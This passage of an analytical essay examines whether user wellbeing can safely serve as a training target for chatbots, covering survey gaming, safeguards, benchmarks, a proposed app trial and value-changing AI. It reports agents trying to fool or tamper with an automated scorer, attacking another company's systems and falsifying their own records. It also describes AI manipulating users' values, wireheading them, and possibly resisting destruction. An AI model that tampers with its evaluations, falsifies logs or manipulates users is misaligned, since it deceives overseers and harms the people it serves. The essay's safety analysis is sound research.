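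The chatbot could learn to raise the value model's prediction without improving the outcome. Anderson and colleagues mention potential-based shaping, which avoids this problem. After each turn, the chatbot receives a bonus equal to the change in the prediction, and the developer sets the prediction to zero when the conversation ends. Suppose the prediction starts at 5, rises to 7, falls to 4 and ends at 0. The bonuses are +2, −3 and −4, totaling −5. Any other path from 5 to 0 gives the same total, so a chatbot gains nothing overall by inflating the prediction partway through. The bonuses help identify which turns mattered during training, while the user's eventual answer still determines which conversations were best. A developer who skips the follow-up and rewards the prediction itself loses this protection.

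The paper proposes combining these signals by setting separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, suitable uncertainty and the user's control, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation.

### Four objections

Some people will find an assistant that looks after their long-term interests intrusive or preachy, so training on ordinary preferences may be the better default. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers can keep that default and let people opt in to a coaching mode. That answers the complaint but makes the mode harder to evaluate, because people who ask for a coach probably differ from those who don't, and comparing the two groups would show little about what coaching does. A developer would have to randomly assign the mode among people who want it.

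A second objection is that long-term follow-ups are noisy, biased and a threat to privacy. The paper proposes making them voluntary and collecting as little data as possible. It adds that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair reply about privacy, since a short voluntary survey reveals much less than the conversations. It is less convincing about noise, because a noisy questionnaire is still inaccurate even if engagement is a flawed measure too.

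The paper responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing to let users pick the role, explain any pushback in terms of the users' stated goals, and let them overrule it. It concedes that defaults and labels can still steer people, and says that someone should audit those too.

Finally, a company could change the product instead of the model's training. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Anderson's group considers such features useful but insufficient, because a model trained for approval will keep undermining them. The flattery trials support this view, since a reminder to take a break doesn't make the model's advice more honest.

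### When follow-ups become the reward

The condition "where validated" is hard to meet. Researchers would validate a follow-up questionnaire on people whose chatbot was not trained on their answers. Once the answers are used as a reward, training favors anything the chatbot does in the weeks before the questionnaire that raises them, whether or not it improves wellbeing.

People regret a choice when they learn that another would have been better, so a chatbot can lower regret by never mentioning the alternatives. It can raise reported progress by talking users into easier goals, and reported clarity by giving confident answers to questions that have no clear answer. Waiting several weeks to measure would not remove these distortions, and the user might never notice them.

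Delaying the question does weaken some of the simpler tricks for raising ratings. A compliment raises a rating given right after it more than one given a month later. Having few follow-up answers also limits how much a chatbot can learn about influencing particular kinds of user, but a value model that turns a few thousand follow-ups into millions of predictions removes part of that protection.

Developers would therefore need to validate the questionnaire again after every round of training, using people who had talked to the newly trained chatbot. Correlations with other measures would not reveal a shift that moves everyone's scores by the same amount, so developers should also check whether people who report a 7 still behave the way people who reported a 7 did before.

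### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard blocks every distortion, and most of them cost money or discard information.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A questioner independent of the AI | Prompting just before the question; reluctance to disappoint the chatbot | Fewer people answer |
| A randomized group without access | Crediting the chatbot with changes it didn't cause | Some people will use another chatbot |
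| Follow-up after use ends | Brief lifts in mood | A tool that helps only during use looks useless |
| Reports from friends or family | Changes in how the user answers | Privacy; lonely users may have nobody to ask |
| Random audits with long interviews | Serious harm to a few people that averages hide | Expensive, and interviewers can miss harm |
| Changing questions | Tuning the product to particular questions | Breaks comparisons over time |
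| Vignettes | Scale shifts | The chatbot may also change how users see other people's lives |
| Tracking of dropouts | Unhappy users disappearing from the average | People who have left are hard to reach |
| Limits instead of maximization | Extreme distortions that appear under strong pressure | Gives up some real improvement |

Having someone independent ask the questions probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because the chatbot then no longer controls what comes just before the question. The survey should reach the user through a separate channel and preferably not mention the chatbot. This doesn't help if the chatbot has lowered the user's standards over several months, because the user will apply those standards in any survey.

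In Kirk's trial, sadness about losing the chatbot rose sharply in the final week, so a survey in the first days after use ends may mostly measure that sadness. A lasting benefit should still be visible a month later. But an app could also help only while people use it, as glasses do, so a developer should survey them during use as well.

Dropouts can bias average wellbeing more than most developers would expect. If wellbeing scores follow a bell curve, losing only the unhappiest 5% of users raises the average by 0.11 standard deviations, which is larger than many of the effects researchers have found in chatbot trials. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same kinds of people still drop out. Even random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem if one group loses more people than the other, as happened in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. A better remedy is to choose some of the missing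 people at random and spend as much as necessary to reach them.

Audits can help detect harms that affect few people. If 2% of real users approved of harmful replies, as in one of the simulated experiments on user feedback, interviews with 150 randomly chosen users would have a 95% chance of including at least one such user. For a harm that affects one user in a thousand, the chance would be only 14%, and the company would need about 3,000 interviews to reach 95%.

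Manheim also discusses making a measure harder for people to game by keeping it secret, randomizing it or choosing it after the fact. He warns that secrecy fades as participants work out what earns rewards, so a secret measure works best if an organization uses it once and then replaces it. Hiding the formula helps even less when a company trains a model on the measure, because the rewards still carry information about the formula and make high-scoring replies more common. Secrecy can protect a held-out measure, mainly by preventing the company's staff from tuning the product to it.

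Changing the questions conflicts with the OECD's advice to keep their exact wording. A developer can get most of the benefits of both changing questions and keeping their wording by agreeing on a pool of established questions and having an outsider draw some at random once the new version is finished. Everyone in the trial answers the same questions in the same week. The developer loses the year-to-year trend but can still compare people with and without the chatbot. Drawing at random also addresses Manheim's concern that choosing measures afterward looks unfair and encourages people to pick whichever result they like.

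Limits reduce the pressure on a measure. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a target has less reason to harass customers than one paid for every additional sale. But people may stop trying once they reach the target, or treat a safety limit as something to aim for. For example, Manheim says airlines may have scheduled crews closer to the maximum working hours once regulators made them record those hours.

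He also recommends "pre-gaming," in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. AI developers can go further by training a disposable copy of the chatbot with simulated users to score as high as possible on the measure, then examining what it learns to do. This would reveal simple tricks before they affected real users, but it would miss tricks that work only on real people.

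### Benchmarks that score the chatbot

Most existing tools measure the chatbot's behavior rather than its effect on users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no tests of a chatbot's behavior. Of these, 460 check for something good, such as encouraging a user to reflect, and 349 check that the chatbot avoids something harmful, such as discouraging other relationships. For each test, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for six turns and tried to make the chatbot fail, and a third judged the conversation. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations.

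The chatbots passed 68.7% of the tests for good behavior and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harm. Pass rates on the harm tests also varied more between chatbots, from 29.8% to 68.4%. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister who kept giving unwanted advice. Under pressure, Gemini 3.7 Flash called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." Real users might well give that reply a thumbs-up, so it helps to add a judge who doesn't share their reasons for liking it.

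The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared. But the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 tests, and on four tests that several of them rated, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They considered the example conversations an adequate test in 20 of 33 assessments. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they measure behavioral proxies for human impact, not the outcomes themselves, so a chatbot can pass a test of supporting independence without making anyone more independent.

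They also suggest that developers feed failures back into training, which would put the scores themselves under optimization pressure. A chatbot could pass a test for encouraging reflection by ending every answer with "What do you think?" The tests for avoiding harm would catch some attempts to pack every desirable behavior into one reply, but only evidence from users could show whether the reflection helped them.

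HumaneBench, one of the benchmarks in ImpactBench, applies a different kind of pressure by telling models to disregard the principles it scores them on. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, describes how the company Building Humane Technology tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scored them on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and long-term wellbeing. All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When told to disregard the principles, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only four kept behaving well.

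HumaneBench shows how easily an instruction can make a model act against its users' interests, which is useful to anyone building an app on a model. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the model to score well on the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents another test of replies, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Their expertise should make its standard for a good reply more credible, but the test doesn't measure what happens to the user after the reply.

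### What companies ask users and what they count

In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, amandango describes a site where users rate how each conversation with an AI application affected them, and which publishes a ranking of the applications. The questions cover how the conversation felt, whether it left people more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted, so no single theory of wellbeing decides the result. Amandango says data covering many years would be ideal but is hard to get, and considers ratings after each conversation a good compromise.

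The weeks-long trials give reason to doubt that compromise. A flattering chatbot that improves people's mood only right after a conversation could rank above a more useful one. Because volunteers supply the ratings, a public ranking would also give companies a reason to send their happiest users to the site. An outside group would fix much of this by inviting a random sample of each product's users and surveying them a month later.

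OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. It says the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness. The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, later reported that returning users remained a key measure of success. Task completion is a sensible measure when someone needs a spreadsheet fixed, but return visits are much weaker evidence that a companion is helping, since a lonely user whose life improves may stop coming back.

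Companies have also studied users' lives directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, defines emotional wellbeing narrowly, using four questionnaires on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use of ChatGPT. This study and Anthropic's survey of Claude users come closer to measuring wellbeing than any benchmark of chatbot replies, but neither included a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

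### A trial for a companion app

The following design combines the safeguards above to test whether a new version of a company's companion app is good for people. The details are invented, but the sample sizes are realistic.

The company trains the app on helpfulness and on a few behaviors in individual replies, such as encouraging users to see their friends and withholding unearned praise. It caps the reward for each behavior. It does not use life satisfaction, mood or return visits to train the app or to choose between candidate versions.

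A university survey team collects the held-out measures, which are life satisfaction, mental health (using the WHO-5) and hours spent with other people in person. The team's messages to participants don't mention the app. The survey includes a few vignettes to detect changes in how participants use the rating scales. The team also asks a friend or relative of some participants for a separate report, and interviews 150 randomly chosen users at length.

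The company randomly assigns adults who sign up either to receive the app immediately or to join a comparison group that is paid to wait seven months. The team surveys everyone at the start and after six months. The first group then stops using the app for a month, and the team surveys both groups again before giving either one access. The team analyzes people in their original groups even if they never open the app or switch to a competitor's, because excluding them would undo the randomization.

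The trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, since effects in earlier trials were often about that small. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

people who finish. If only 37% return, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the company has to recruit about 4,200 people per group. It should also phone 300 randomly chosen nonrespondents from each group, because a large sample doesn't correct for unhappy people leaving.

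Before the trial begins, the company publishes a stopping rule that states which result would make it withdraw the new version. It could promise to release the version only if the 95% confidence interval for every held-out measure rules out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations or more. With 1,570 people per group, the interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate below −0.03 on any measure would block the release.

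This rule is strict. An app with no effect would pass on any one measure 80% of the time, but on all three only about half the time if the measures were unrelated. If people's later scores correlate at .70 with their scores on the starting survey, adjusting for the starting scores narrows the interval to about 0.05 in each direction, and the same app then passes on all three about 93% of the time.

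Passing shows only that the app is unlikely to do much harm on average. The company should be allowed to advertise it as good for wellbeing only if the interval for life satisfaction or the WHO-5 is entirely above zero, both during use and after the month's break. The interviewers can halt the trial at any time if they find serious harm, such as the app encouraging someone to stop eating.

If the app fails, the company keeps the old version on the market, and the survey team draws new questions from the pool for the next attempt. Adjusting the app and repeating the trial with the same questions until a version passed would turn the held-out measures into targets for selection. If ten equally good versions were tested on 1,570 people each, the winner would look about 0.04 standard deviations better than average through luck alone.

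## Would any measure hold against a far more capable AI?

Probably no self-report would hold against a sufficiently capable AI system, not even an honest answer to an independent survey months later, because the system could have changed the person who answers.

A system that plans over years has more opportunities to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that some kinds of influence take many steps, and that influence which lowers reward at first is worthwhile only if the system has time to make up the loss. But longer planning can also help users, because the system then takes delayed bad effects into account. A recommender that looks one step ahead will show clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it because disappointed users stop trusting its recommendations.

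An AI that knew each person well could also influence them more easily. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that understood a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could tailor its persuasion to that user and gradually shift what they want in commercially useful directions.

A far more capable AI could raise the wellbeing people honestly report by stimulating pleasure directly, lowering the standards by which they judge their lives, or changing what they value. If it could also access the surveys and databases, it could raise the recorded scores without changing people at all.

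### Direct stimulation and the experience machine

Wireheading originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centers with an electrode, and the term now also covers drugs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces it to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with such electrodes stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Happiness*, a chapter in the AI Safety Book textbook, warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness might wirehead humanity. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his earlier proposal to reward AI for people's happy expressions might lead it to alter people so that they express more happiness.

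Suppose the stimulation works, and people feel wonderful for the rest of their lives. A hedonist would say that their wellbeing has risen, so the measure hasn't failed. The hedonist might still ask whether the electrode gives pleasure or only a craving for more, since the rats' behavior shows wanting and not necessarily liking. An objective list theorist would say that these people have lost friendship, knowledge and achievement, so a measure that shows an improvement has failed badly. Better data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the two can agree completely about how the people feel.

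Nozick's experience machine, described in the first section, is meant to show that hedonism is wrong. In his 1989 version, everyone else can plug in too, so your duties to others shouldn't affect your choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that in studies of two versions of the story, 84% and 71% of people preferred reality.

People who refused Nozick's experience machine may simply have preferred the life they already had. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected to the machine, only 13% chose reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that this status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He also asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life connected, and 55% chose the machine for her. Defenders of Nozick's argument now compare two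 lives that feel identical, one real and one inside a machine. In one test, more than 90% preferred the real one, but participants couldn't give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good.

The 13% is a reason for caution in measuring wellbeing. If a developer wireheaded people and then asked whether they wanted to stop, most would probably say no, and their answers would be little evidence of whether they were better off.

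Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions the usual view that desire theories escape Nozick's objection. One difficulty is that, on a desire theory, the few people who want to plug into the machine would be better off inside it. An AI that could change what people want could make that true of nearly everyone.

### When the AI changes the person who judges it

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and a follow-up survey would correctly record that she is satisfied.

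In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. To analyze cases like Alice's, Carroll and colleagues let the reward $R_\theta$ depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$.

In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at +10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100 and a day without it at −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Over ten days, the totals are:

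| What the AI does | Judged by Bob's original values | Judged by his new values | Judged by his values each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories daily | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

Daily exposure is terrible by his old values but excellent by his new ones. An AI that maximizes the last column will choose daily exposure if it plans at least three days ahead. Over two days, the +100 only cancels the initial −100, so leaving him alone scores higher.

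Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple settings in which the AI can irreversibly switch a person from one set of values to another. If the person can be more satisfied on average with the new values than they could ever be with the old ones, an AI that maximizes satisfaction at each moment will always make the switch, given a long enough horizon. Suppose the best real help would lead a user to rate their life a 7, while lowering their standards would eventually lead to a 9. Under the proof's conditions, an AI that plans far enough ahead will lower the standards.

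### Whose values should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI that can change people. They apply the standards to two example cases, Bob and Derek, the second of which comes from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being a poet.

| Values that count | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Main cost |
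|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks in old values and can make him miserable |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping him improve his values |
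| Those he has at each moment, if the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Those of one chosen "correct" self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Those of every self he could become, all of whom must accept the policy | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

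A delayed survey asks people for a verdict after their values may have changed, so it comes closest to judging by their final values. That standard gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. Even if the AI can act only once, it scores best by converting Bob.

Judging by people's original values seems safer, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their values. If a therapy chatbot learns a user's values while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

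Requiring every self to agree would protect Bob and Derek, but it would also block changes that many people would welcome. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want more nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. If the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no formula that uses only those numbers can get both cases right.

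*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and that schools and addiction clinics already do so deliberately. It proposes regulating this influence so that people's values stay coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs and endorsed on reflection, with limits to guard against manipulation. This would help distinguish Diana from Bob. But an AI that can change what people value can probably also change what they endorse on reflection, so someone would have to check that endorsement without relying on the AI.

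### Reaching the instrument

An AI could tamper with a measure without persuading anyone. It could edit the answers, or work out who will receive the survey and treat those people better than everyone else.

AI agents have already shown interest in how their evaluations work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in which many were given tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents worked together to look for ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and attacked another company's systems. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small-scale, but it relied heavily on other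 AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, so it may have missed others.

That test didn't involve wellbeing, but a wellbeing target could put an AI in a similar position. Some people's lives won't improve much whatever a chatbot does, so cheating may be the only way to raise their scores. Holding a measure out of training may not prevent this. If a system's continued use depends on a held-out survey, a system that plans ahead may have a reason to find out who will answer it and when.

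The term wireheading also covers an AI that manipulates the measurement of its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that the remedy is to build systems in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. This is difficult, but investigators can at least compare altered records with a protected copy. If an AI has instead changed people's standards or values, their answers accurately record what they now think, and there may be no discrepancy to find.

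### Learned wellbeing functions

A developer could train a model to estimate how good or bad a situation is for people, instead of asking users how they feel. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained one on people's ratings of written scenarios, and *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) extended the idea to video. In the AI Safety Book's examples, pulling a lever to divert a train from three people to one scores −4.6, and not pulling it scores −7.9. Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger scores −6. Amazon's Alexa once gave a ten-year-old girl this suggestion when she asked for a challenge, and such a model could have filtered it out.

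The book proposes using such a function as an "artificial conscience." The AI still pursues its ordinary task, but a separate model lowers the estimated value $Q$ of any action whose predicted wellbeing $U$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$Q'(a)=\begin{cases}Q(a)-\gamma & \text{if } U(a)<\tau\\ Q(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty $\gamma$ discourages serious harm without making the AI maximize happiness.

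A fixed function has an advantage over surveys when an AI lowers people's standards. If Alice stops worrying about her health, her own ratings rise, but the function still applies the standards of the people who rated the training scenarios. Bob's conversion would not affect it either. The drawback is that the function judges everybody by those raters' values, including people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

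Wireheading is harder for the function to handle. A function trained to predict pleasantness might give lifelong stimulation an excellent score, and the raters had no experience of such a life. A capable AI could also search for plans that the function wrongly scores as safe. Using the function only as a filter reduces the pressure on it, but the AI can still use any plan that the filter wrongly passes.

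### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behavior that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies the idea to AI agents. The developer sets an acceptable range for several criteria, without combining them into a single score. The agent looks for policies whose expected results fall within that range, and uses safety and performance criteria to choose among those that do.

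Giving an AI a target to reach, instead of a total to maximize, can remove the reason for extreme strategies. Suppose the target for Bob's AI is a ten-day total of at least 100, judged by his values each day. Leaving him alone gives exactly 100, so the AI can meet the target without converting him, whereas a maximizer would convert him because that gives 800. But if the developer sets the target at 200, the AI can reach it only by showing him conspiracy theories. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a related problem in a simple learning model, which never stops exploring when its target is too high.

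A satisficing AI can also reach an ordinary target by bad means. If the target is for a miserable user to report at least a 6, lowering their standards may be easier than improving their life, and giving them a mild dose of a drug may be easier still. The safety criteria would have to rule these methods out. Satisficing therefore gives more protection to people who are already doing fairly well than to people who need help.

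### Protecting people's options

Some researchers would have AI protect people's power to pursue their own goals rather than protect their happiness. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that makes people's goals easier to reach, even though it doesn't know what those goals are. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains agents to increase the influence of a person's actions, and these agents could help in a cooking video game.

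Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the most detailed version. For every goal $g$ that a person might have, the AI estimates their ability $C_g$ to achieve it, from 0 to 1. With the parameter value they recommend, the person's power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^2.$$

Someone who can reliably achieve any one of four goals has 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each has $\log_2(4\times0.25)=0$ bits. The formula therefore gives reliable options more weight than unlikely ones.

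This measure of power resists all three strategies better than a happiness score does. A person who can only lie under an electrode can achieve almost no other goals, so wireheading them would destroy nearly all their power. Persuading people to want less or changing their values would not raise the score, because the formula counts possible goals, whether or not people hold them.

The approach has other attractive consequences. In one example, where people give a mistaken command 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once before it obeys. The AI would also usually let people pause it. But it would probably stop them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps them coordinate, and might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. They recommend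 against fully maximizing the score, since it almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

Even a perfect measure of people's options wouldn't measure their wellbeing. A widower with money, good health and free evenings has many options but may be desperately lonely. Marriage and children close off options that many people are glad to lose.

### Letting people refuse

A developer could also leave the final judgment to users and make sure they can say no. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human." Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that each person has to discover their own values, so developers shouldn't train assistants to embody a predetermined set of good ones. An objective list can also include autonomy, which would count against imposing even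 a pleasant experience on someone.

The right to refuse protects people well against wireheading if the AI has to ask first, since most people say they would turn down the experience machine. It protects them much less once they are connected, because De Brigard's result suggests that most would then want to stay.

People may never have an obvious moment to refuse when their standards are lowered or their values changed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing an AI changed what people did without detectably changing how they evaluated it, except that people whose AI used personal context felt more influenced by it. Asking users whether an AI is influencing them may therefore give a better warning than asking whether they like it. Continued use is weak evidence of consent, because a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies (*What Social Media Teaches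 Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, 2026).

People could set limits in advance, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. That would protect her from an assistant that wears down her resolve. But she might later have a good reason to change her mind, and somebody would then have to decide whether that reason was her own or came from the assistant.
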